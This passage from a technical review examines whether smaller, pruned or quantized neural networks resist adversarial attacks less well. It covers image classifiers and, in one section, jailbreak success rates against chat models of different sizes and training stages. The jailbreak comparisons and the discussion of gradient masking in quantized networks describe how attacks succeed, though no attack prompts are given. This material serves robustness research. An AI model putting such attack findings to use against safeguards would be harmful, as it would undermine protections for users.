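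The apparent conflict comes from the abundance regime, but extra features don't always mean more crowding. If adversarial training doubled the effective features in a 512-unit layer from 20 to 40, ψ would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, and the network could still give every effective feature its own perpendicular direction. Bereska and colleagues report most changes relative to the original count, which doesn't show whether the layers that gained features had more features than neurons. Even a more crowded layer might be safer if its features were better arranged, for example in opposite pairs.

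The expansion contradicts only the claim that a network must represent fewer features to become robust. They overstate this in their abstract, where they say it contradicts the broader hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. They also don't report robust accuracy alongside the feature counts in the main text, so readers can't tell from it whether the networks that gained features became more robust than those that lost them. They leave open whether superposition causally affects robustness, and propose testing this by restricting superposition directly.

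### Moderate and extreme pruning

In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues argue that moderate pruning improves robustness by limiting a network's response to small input changes, while heavy pruning harms it by leaving weight matrices badly conditioned. Unlike Savostianova and colleagues, they include zero singular values when calculating the condition number κ, so κ becomes infinite when pruning sets an entire row or column of a square matrix to zero.

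Their theorem relates κ to the local Lipschitz constant L of the difference between two class scores:

L ≤ 2κ(W)‖W‖.

They reason that pruning shrinks ‖W‖, so κ must grow unless L also shrinks. But the inequality is too weak to show that a large κ does harm. A single layer can't stretch a change by more than ‖W‖, which already gives L ≤ 2‖W‖. Since κ is never below 1, including it only loosens the bound.

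Feng and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty meant to keep its layers well conditioned. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks.

| Weights removed | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining weights. Robust accuracy fell by 4.3 points without the penalty and by about half a point with it. But the penalty acts on the overall size of each layer's weights, which limits the largest singular value without directly raising the smallest. Although the condition numbers fell, smaller weights could have improved robustness for other reasons.

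Evidence that moderate pruning helps is also mixed. With Feng and colleagues' method, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% in the unpruned network to 72.8% with 90% of the weights removed, but networks pruned with the two earlier methods they tested, HYDRA and MAD, became less robust as pruning increased. The gain depends on how the network is pruned and trained, not just on sparsity.

Their results also allow a rough test of whether the damage depends on task difficulty and capacity. They pruned VGG-16 (14.7 million weights) and the wide residual network (36.5 million) on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of robust accuracy that each network lost as pruning rose from 90% to 95%, calculated from their AutoAttack results.

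| Network and task | HYDRA | MAD | Feng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 14% | 12% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network lost less than the smaller one with every method, as expected if it had more spare capacity. It lost more on CIFAR-100, the harder task, which also fits the conditional view. But there it lost a greater share than the smaller network, the opposite of what that view predicts. The networks also differ in design, and VGG-16 started with lower robust accuracy, but the reversal still suggests that the number of weights is a poor measure of spare capacity.

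### What this view predicts for compression

Bereska and colleagues also compressed networks directly, but they didn't attack them. They took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and projected their activations into fewer dimensions. The network for reversing sequences began with 45 dimensions but used only about 12 effective features. As the dimensions shrank, ψ rose from about 0.3 towards 1. Past that point, the network lost features instead of packing them more tightly, and eventually it failed at the task.

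Bereska and colleagues think this happened because the features in these tasks are active on most inputs, so overlapping them would cause constant errors. A network could overlap sparse features, which are rarely active, and stay accurate on ordinary inputs, but it would become easier to attack.

The conditional view predicts that compression will reduce robustness once capacity falls below what the robust task needs, which may happen well before clean accuracy suffers. Suppose a layer needs 100 units to classify clean images and 300 to classify attacked ones. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 400 should do little damage, and could help if it removes unnecessary sensitivity. Cutting it to 200 should reduce robust accuracy but leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting it to 50 should reduce both. A harder task would raise both requirements, so a cut that is harmless on digits could do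 damage on photographs. The prediction applies mainly to networks trained to resist attacks, since an ordinary classifier may have little robustness to lose.

This view is hard to refute if researchers infer capacity only from the outcome, concluding that a network had capacity to spare whenever compression does no harm and too little whenever it does. A fair test would fix the training method and the attack, vary task difficulty and the amount of compression independently, and check whether robust accuracy starts to fall at lighter compression on harder tasks. It would also need to test each compression method separately, because a network may have too little width but enough numerical precision, or the reverse.

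## Do smaller models resist attack less?

Among adversarially trained image classifiers, larger networks usually resist attack better, although a well-trained small network can be more robust than a badly trained large one. Results for language models are mixed, partly because models of different sizes also differ in safety training and general ability.

### A threshold on handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, then repeatedly doubled its width. The smallest version had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. When trained normally, it classified clean digits accurately. But when they trained it against PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, it predicted the same digit for every image, which is right about 10% of the time.

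In their paper on the law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke work out the parameter counts behind this experiment. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, when the layers were four times as wide as in the smallest network. It reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. (Stronger attacks, with more steps and restarts, lowered the accuracy of a network of that size to 89%.)

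They then compare these numbers with the minimum set by their law of robustness, about nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d), so nd is about 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires between 1 and 10 million parameters, which overlaps the upper part of the observed range.

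Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, which makes rough agreement easy. The law also concerns errors on the training data and sensitivity to straight-line distance, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under a per-pixel limit. Finally, the law doesn't explain a sudden jump, because it describes a gradual trade-off in which the minimum Lipschitz constant falls with the square root of the parameter count.

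The jump may be due more to the training method than to network size. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports that a modified form of adversarial training avoided the collapse at every network size, except in one setting at the smallest size. The original experiment is still good evidence that resisting attacks takes more capacity than classifying clean images, but 200,000 parameters isn't a fixed minimum even for MNIST.

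Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust classifier for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks researchers had trained robustly for the task by 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion.

### Larger image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size more systematically. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. For synthetic images of a given quality, they fitted the loss with

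L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A smaller network has a larger first term, but training on more images can compensate by shrinking the second. This works only up to a point, because no amount of data reduces the first term.

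In practice, smaller networks had considerable room to compensate for their size. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for an earlier record holder with 267 million, because the smaller network saw more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more computation to match the performance of the full-size one, which works out to roughly 2.2 times as many images.

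Their best result, 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, came from a network larger than any they had used to fit the formula. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with further scaling. One reason is that some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. When three members of the team classified the images that had fooled their best network, the results implied an average human accuracy of about 90% on the whole attacked test set. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark rather than from too few parameters.

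RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores classifiers with AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 list, which lets attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255, includes 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports parameter counts and new measurements for some of the leaderboard's ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images and a limit of 4/255. The table compares two families of networks and one architecture trained by different researchers. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

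| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, small | 26.3 million | 74.5% | 43.1% | 42% |
| XCiT, medium | 46.4 million | 75.3% | 47.0% | 38% |
| XCiT, large | 103.8 million | 75.8% | 49.6% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 28.6 million | 73.4% | 50.1% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 50.3 million | 75.0% | 53.6% | 29% |
| Swin-B, 2022 | 87.8 million | 75.3% | 38.8% | 48% |
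| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 million | 79.1% | 53.1% | 33% |

Within each family, the larger networks were more robust, and the attack overturned a smaller share of their correct answers. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the widest network was the most robust once its training suited its size. But parameter count predicts robustness poorly when the design or training also differs. The tiny ConvNeXt matched the large XCiT with just over a quarter of the parameters, and two Swin-B networks of the same size differed by 14 points.

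*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more regular trend, in which the error rate falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, that figure averages over random changes, masks and ordinary image damage, so it is weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

### Language models trained as classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mainly turned language models into classifiers, because jailbreaks are hard to score and a classifier's errors are unambiguous. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB), and deciding which of two words is longer. They tried three attacks that add a short string to the text: random strings,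 a gradient-free search (BEAST), and a stronger gradient-based search (GCG). They counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it already made were not counted as vulnerability.

Among models without adversarial training, larger ones resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no clear difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed.

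These results only partly fit the view that the effect of size on robustness depends on task difficulty. Even the smallest Pythia model detected spam with 98% accuracy, which left little room for improvement, and larger models weren't reliably more robust on that task. Film reviews were harder for the smallest model, and size did improve robustness. But word length was about as hard for the smallest model as film reviews (88% and 86% clean accuracy), and the largest model reached 96% on both. If difficulty on clean inputs determined whether size improves robustness, size should have had similar effects on these two tasks, but it didn't.

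Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, attacking the current model each time and adding the attacked examples to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%, so small models could learn to resist these attacks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round took more. They kept any advantage they had started with but didn't widen it.

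Size mattered more when the attacks used in testing differed from those used in training. When models trained on strings at the end of a text were tested on strings inserted slightly earlier, the larger ones kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the start of the text.

Attackers also benefit from more computation. On the spam task, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Howe and colleagues found this at every model size they tested, but larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. They suggest that if this trend continues at larger sizes, defence could eventually take less computation than attack.

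In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large needs about four times as much defensive computation (95% interval 2.6 to 6 times). A small model therefore takes less computation to defend in total, but more per parameter. The training recipe varied somewhat with model size, so the exponent may not reflect size alone.

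### Jailbreaks within one model family

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve chat models the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows success rates for two model families. The last column subtracts all incoherent replies (those that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply), in case the judge wrongly counted them as successes.

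| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

Incoherent replies may account for much of the gap between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The middle column suggests a strong effect of size, but the last column shows almost no difference between these two models. Subtracting all the incoherent replies is deliberately harsh, since the judge probably didn't count every one as a success.

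The large drop at 70 billion parameters remains after the subtraction, but Pal ran the smaller models locally with 4-bit weights and reached the larger ones through hosted services, which may use different settings or add their own filters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of quantization. Neither factor explains all the results. Only 25.4% of the jailbreaks worked on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and ran at 4 bits, while 41.0% worked on Mixtral, a hosted model with 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token.

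Small models also refused plain requests, those made without a jailbreak, less often. Pal compares the odds of a successful attack, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Jailbreaks raised these odds from 0.13 to 2.4 for the smallest Qwen model, about 18 times, and from 0.018 to 0.14 for the largest, about 8 times. Across all twelve models, the average increase was only slightly larger for small models than for large ones, and a plausible rate of judging errors would remove that difference. Jailbreaks therefore succeeded more often on small models largely because those models were already weaker at refusing plain requests.

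The effect of size also depends on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten attempts per request against Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 99% to 81% to 73% as the models grew. For template attacks, which take little compute, it fell only from 99% to 98% to 94%.

The computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Most of the 20-fold rise reflects the extra computation needed to run a model about 15 times as large, since each step of the gradient attack runs the target more than a hundred times. The rise is a real obstacle for an attacker, but most of it is not evidence that the larger model refuses better.

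Other comparisons give conflicting results on how size affects vulnerability. *JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in the Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) families. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), a gradient attack's success rate rose with model size, from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. These models were distilled and may have inherited different amounts of safety training from their teacher. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests and attacks, showed no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal points out that this range leaves out the very small models that did worst in the newer tests.

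Many small models resist attack poorly. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested 15 model families against 12 attack methods and found that attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 61% of the models. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Two StableLM versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of these plain requests, about four times the rate of the 12-billion version. But some small models refuse fairly well. The average attack success rate was between 20% and 40% for the Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 families.

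### Safety training, data and chance

Training can affect a model's resistance to attack more than size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested copies of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, saved after each stage of training and released by its developers. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example answers, 67% after it was trained on preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This 40-point increase is much larger than the 5-point difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models under the same attack.

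*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and placed GPT-OSS-20B among the three safest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attack success rates tended to fall as model size increased across seven models, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and only 31% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

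Size may help mainly by making safety training more effective. Canale cites an experiment in which models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training didn't. Howe and colleagues likewise found that size helped their classifiers inconsistently, while Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, became steadily more robust with size. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that training after the initial stage is the main influence on safety, but suggests that models below some size may lack the capacity to apply safety principles generally.

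If such a minimum exists, it doesn't prevent small models from improving. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applied one safety training method to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The training cut safety errors by 16 to 30 percentage points at every size.

Data and chance also affect the comparison. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different collections of text. The models came from DataDecide, a public set with three models per collection that differ only in random seed. Each model went through the safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The choice of text explained about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, differences between initial training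 runs on the same text explained 32%, and the order of the safety training data explained 19%, although all three estimates are very uncertain.

Half of the variation was between models with the same size, training text and safety method. Researchers who compare one small model with one large one could easily mistake such chance differences for an effect of size. Most jailbreak studies have only one training run at each size, because repeating the initial training of a large model is extremely expensive.

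### What a small model cannot do

A model may fail to produce harmful content because it lacks the ability, not because it refuses. If an attack counts as successful only when the answer is correct and useful, a weak model that agrees to everything can score as fairly safe.

Jailbreaks can also reduce a model's capabilities, especially in weaker models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five benchmarks. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort setting. Two models with the same attack success rate may therefore pose different risks, because the stronger one gives more useful answers once it complies.

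Ability also determines whether a model understands a disguised request. Suppose a small model understands 40% of such requests and complies with half of those, while a large one understands 90% and complies with 30% of those. The attack succeeds 20% of the time against the small model and 27% against the large one, even though the large model refuses a larger share of the requests it understands. This could explain some cases in which larger models look weaker. Canale cites a related result for jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, which needed fewer examples to succeed against larger models.

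When another language model writes the attack prompts, that model's ability also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general knowledge test predicts how often such attacks succeed. A test that uses the same attacker against every target will therefore tend to make larger models look safer, but a more capable attacker could shrink their advantage.

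## Does pruning or quantizing an image classifier make it easier to attack?

Comparing a network with its own compressed copy avoids many of the problems of comparing models that different people trained at different sizes, but the result depends on whether the original network was robust to begin with. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked ordinary classifiers of five widths on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the PGD attack reduced the accuracy of every one to less than 1%. Compression can't make such a network much worse by that measure, but it can still change how large a perturbation the attacker needs or how well a weaker attack works.

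### Pruning ordinary classifiers

Early experiments measured weaker signs of robustness. Guo and colleagues, whose theory predicted that sparsity could help, repeatedly removed the smallest weights from ordinary digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and retrained them after each round. The classifiers at first became more resistant, both to one-step attacks and to attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network. Past some level of sparsity, their resistance fell, sometimes before their accuracy on unaltered images did.

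They also tested two heavily pruned digit classifiers from an earlier paper on pruning. A fully connected network with 98.2% of its weights removed had 38.2% accuracy under a one-step attack, compared with 26.6% for the original. But it was less robust by another measure, since the average straight-line change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11. A convolutional network with 99.1% of its weights removed was less robust by both measures. Its accuracy under the one-step attack fell from 78.9% to 67.9%, and the average change needed fell from 2.72 to 1.74.

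Making the activations sparse had a similar effect. In the fully connected network, Guo and colleagues used a penalty to raise the share of units that output zero in the last hidden layer. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as that share went from 45% to 76%, then dropped to 21.0% when the share reached 95%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points throughout.

### Pruning networks trained to resist attack

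Ye and colleagues asked whether a small robust network has to start out large. They trained a network on attacked images while gradually pushing it towards a sparse set of weights, then compared the pruned network with one of the same size that had adversarial training from scratch.

On MNIST, with attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, their smallest network scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked images when trained from scratch. Mądry and colleagues' smallest network had failed in the same way. When they instead pruned a network eight times as wide down to the same size, it reached 97.3% clean and 92.2% robust accuracy. The small network therefore had enough capacity to be robust, but ordinary adversarial training from scratch didn't make it robust. Seven ways of setting the initial weights, with ten random seeds each, rarely helped. Copying the starting weights from a larger network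 didn't help either, at least at the smallest size.

Pruning had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for ResNet18, with filters removed until each layer had the stated width. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Width | From scratch, clean | From scratch, robust | Pruned from full width, clean | Pruned from full width, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.7% | 49.3% | – | – |
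| 1/2 | 77.3% | 47.3% | 81.8% | 48.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 45.0% | 78.9% | 47.2% |
| 1/8 | 71.2% | 42.5% | 71.8% | 42.9% |
| 1/16 | 57.2% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Pruning gave higher robust accuracy than training from scratch at every width, though by less than a point at two of them. Robust accuracy still fell 11 points from the full network to the narrowest pruned one. This was because the narrower networks classified fewer images correctly before the attack. The attack caused errors on 40–41% of the images that each pruned network had classified correctly, the same share as in the full network.

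These experiments mostly removed the smallest weights. But a small weight that matters little on clean images may matter a great deal under attack, so *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses attacked images to learn which weights to remove. It gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. At each training step, the network uses only the highest-scoring weights, but the method adjusts all the scores, including those of unused weights, based on the loss on attacked images. After 20 passes through the data, it deletes the low-scoring weights and retrains the rest on attacked images.

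They tested it with a VGG16 network on the CIFAR-10 dataset, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The last column, calculated from the accuracies of HYDRA's networks, shows the share of their correct answers that the attack made wrong.

| Weights removed | Trained small, robust | Smallest weights removed, robust | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, robust | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
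| 0% | – | – | 82.7% | 51.9% | 37% |
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 39% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 38% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 43% |

The choice of weights mattered most under heavy pruning. With 99% of weights removed, HYDRA kept 7.6 points more robust accuracy than removing the smallest weights did, and the attack began to overturn a larger share of correct answers. Masking is unlikely to explain HYDRA's results, because Sehwag and colleagues found the same trend using up to 1,000 steps and 100 restarts, and using attacks that need no gradients. They also pruned networks trained for certified robustness, which is measured by a mathematical guarantee instead of an attack. With one such training method, removing 90% of VGG16's weights lowered its certified accuracy only from 61.1% to 60.7%.

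Pruning can even create robustness. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinary VGG16 with 0% accuracy under PGD and used attacked images to choose half of its weights to delete. With the other weights unchanged, the network had 43.5% robust accuracy. Deleting the right weights can therefore provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does, so it is hard to judge a pruned network's robustness without knowing how its designers chose which weights to delete.

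### Testing the methods against each other

By 2024, researchers had proposed at least 26 ways of pruning a network while preserving its robustness, but had tested them on different networks with attacks of different strengths. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. They re-ran the methods that had usable code on the same networks and data. AutoAttack gave robust accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than those earlier papers had obtained with PGD alone.

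The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for some of the methods. HARP learns which weights to remove and how much to prune from each layer. FlyingBird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, prunes during adversarial training and restores deleted weights that prove useful. PwoA retrains the pruned network to imitate the unpruned one without using attacked images. The methods in the last two rows remove the smallest weights, either taking the same share from every layer or using a simple formula called LAMP to set each layer's share.

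| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| Smallest weights, equal shares | – | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Smallest weights, LAMP | – | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |

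Piras and colleagues emphasize how well the simple approach does. LAMP adds no overhead, yet at 99% sparsity it beat five of the ten more elaborate methods they tested. (Two of those five, MAD and RST, fell well short of their published results when Piras and colleagues re-ran them.) The best methods still beat LAMP, by about 4 points at 90% sparsity and 8.5 at 99%. Piras and colleagues think FlyingBird and HARP do best because both let some layers keep more weights than others.

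HARP and PwoA started from the same unpruned network, which had 81.3% clean accuracy. After HARP removed 99% of the weights, clean accuracy rose to 83.1%, but robust accuracy fell by 4 points. After PwoA removed the same share, the network still classified 76.3% of clean images correctly, but the attack caused it to misclassify 62% of those images, up from 39% before pruning. The use of attacked images during retraining may explain much of the difference between the two methods, though they also distribute the pruning differently across layers.

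The ranking also depends on the size of the attack. Piras and colleagues measured the smallest change to each image that fooled the classifier and compared three leading methods over a range of limits on the size of the change. HARP was the most robust against small changes, FlyingBird against changes near the usual limit of 8/255, and HYDRA against large ones.

*S2AP* (2025) modifies how pruning methods such as HARP and HYDRA choose which weights to keep, and reports higher robust accuracy with little or no loss of clean accuracy. It also claims to be the first to test this kind of pruning on vision transformers. In 2026, *Domain-Aware Pruning* compared an 80%-sparse network with a dense one on two datasets that mix photographs with drawings and other styles. The sparse network did better under PGD at nearly every attack size, even on the dataset where its clean accuracy was slightly lower.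 However, the dense network had ordinary training, while the sparse one used a method meant to remove weights that behave differently across image styles, so the advantage may come from that method and not from sparsity.

### How rounding changes a perturbation

Quantization could protect a network by rounding away a small perturbation, but it can also enlarge one. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to whole numbers. If an attack moves an activation from 2.1 to 2.3, both values round to 2 and the change disappears. If it moves another from 2.4 to 2.6, the rounded value goes from 2 to 3, so the change grows from 0.2 to 1.

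If activations are spread evenly between whole numbers, shifting each by 0.2 pushes about one in five across a rounding threshold. Across 100 units, these shifts have a Euclidean length of 2. After rounding, about 20 units change by 1 and the rest don't change, so the length increases to about 4.5. Rounding therefore reduces the disturbance only when most values are well away from a threshold, as the many units at zero are.

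Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the first layer's activations in a wide residual network to 3 bits and compared its response to clean and attacked images. Rounding shrank the difference for the smallest attacks but enlarged it when pixels could change by more than about 3/255. Each layer can amplify the perturbation it receives, so one that is small enough for rounding to absorb at first may be too large by the time it reaches later layers.

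Rounding the image itself avoids this growth. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces each image to a few brightness levels before classification. In its examples, three levels removed the effect of the attack, six removed only part of it, and twenty made almost no difference. However, this defence changes the input and doesn't make the network smaller.

Rounding only the weights has a milder effect. It changes a weight matrix W to W + E, where E holds the rounding errors, which changes the layer's response to a perturbation δ by Eδ. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) measures this error by the Lipschitz constant of E, which for Euclidean distance is its largest singular value. If W stretches perturbations by a maximum factor of 1.9 and E's maximum is no more than 0.05, the rounded layer's maximum is between 1.85 and 1.95. The errors can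 still accumulate over many layers, but at high precision they start very small.

Lin and colleagues tested activation rounding on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. They computed gradients as if the rounding weren't there, so that rounding couldn't hide the gradients from the attack. They also trained networks with a penalty that keeps the singular values of every layer close to 1, to stop changes to the input from growing as they pass through the network.

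| Bits per activation | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Rounding the ordinary network to 5 bits lowered its score by 9 points under attack but barely changed it on clean images. With the penalty, rounding instead raised the score under attack slightly, by at most 3 points. Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which raised the full-precision network's score by 10 points. This fits the evidence from low-rank networks, where controlling the singular values also recovered robustness.

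But a one-step attack is a weak test. An ordinary ResNet in Ye and colleagues' experiments had the same 94.8% clean accuracy but scored 0% under PGD with the same limit per pixel. The drop from 39.3% to 30.2% therefore shows that rounding made a weak attack more effective, but the full-precision network may still have been vulnerable to a stronger one.

### Low-precision networks that only seemed robust

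Binarized networks take quantization to its limit by allowing only the values +1 and −1 in their hidden layers. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) found that these networks at first seemed much more robust than full-precision ones. Under a one-step attack on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, their widest binary network kept 78% accuracy, while the full-precision version kept 17%. But when they added a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers, the binary network's accuracy dropped to 16%.

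The scaling factor mattered because the unscaled binary networks produced unusually large class scores, about four times those of the other networks in one comparison. With only two classes, if the right one scores 5 higher than the wrong one, the network gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a usable gradient. If both scores are four times as large, the gap is 20 and that probability falls to about two in a billion. The gradient shrinks with it and can be rounded to zero. Multiplying every score by four doesn't change which one is highest, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the attack no longer has a usable gradient to follow.

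Galloway and colleagues also tested the binary network with a transferred attack. They trained a small full-precision network to imitate it, attacked the imitation, and gave the resulting images to the binary network. Its accuracy fell to 39%, half its accuracy under the direct attack. The full-precision network's accuracy was 73% under the same procedure. An indirect attack should not beat a direct one that has full access to the weights, so this result is strong evidence of masking.

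Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, made the direct attack work by rescaling the network's scores before computing gradients, which doesn't change its decisions. Their modified attacks almost always succeeded on quantized networks, across several architectures and image datasets.

Galloway and colleagues also tried choosing some of the binary weights at random each time the network ran, so that an iterative attack faces a slightly different network at every step. On MNIST, one such network kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of a strong attack that reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero. After 1,000 steps its accuracy was down to 38%, so the randomness was at least partly delaying the attack rather than preventing it. Lin and colleagues classify this defence as another form of gradient masking. They also re-implemented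 a different quantization defence and found that its robustness came from masked gradients. Under transferred attacks, it did worse than a full-precision network.

In a fairer comparison, Galloway and colleagues used adversarial training with PGD on both binary and full-precision networks, then tested them with a one-step attack. Extra width made up for the binary network's lost precision, as the conditional view predicts. With 64 filters in the first layer, the binary network scored 67% and the full-precision network 80%. With 128 filters, the scores were 74% and 83%, and with 256 they were about equal, at 86% and 85%.

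### Whether attacks carry over to the compressed copy

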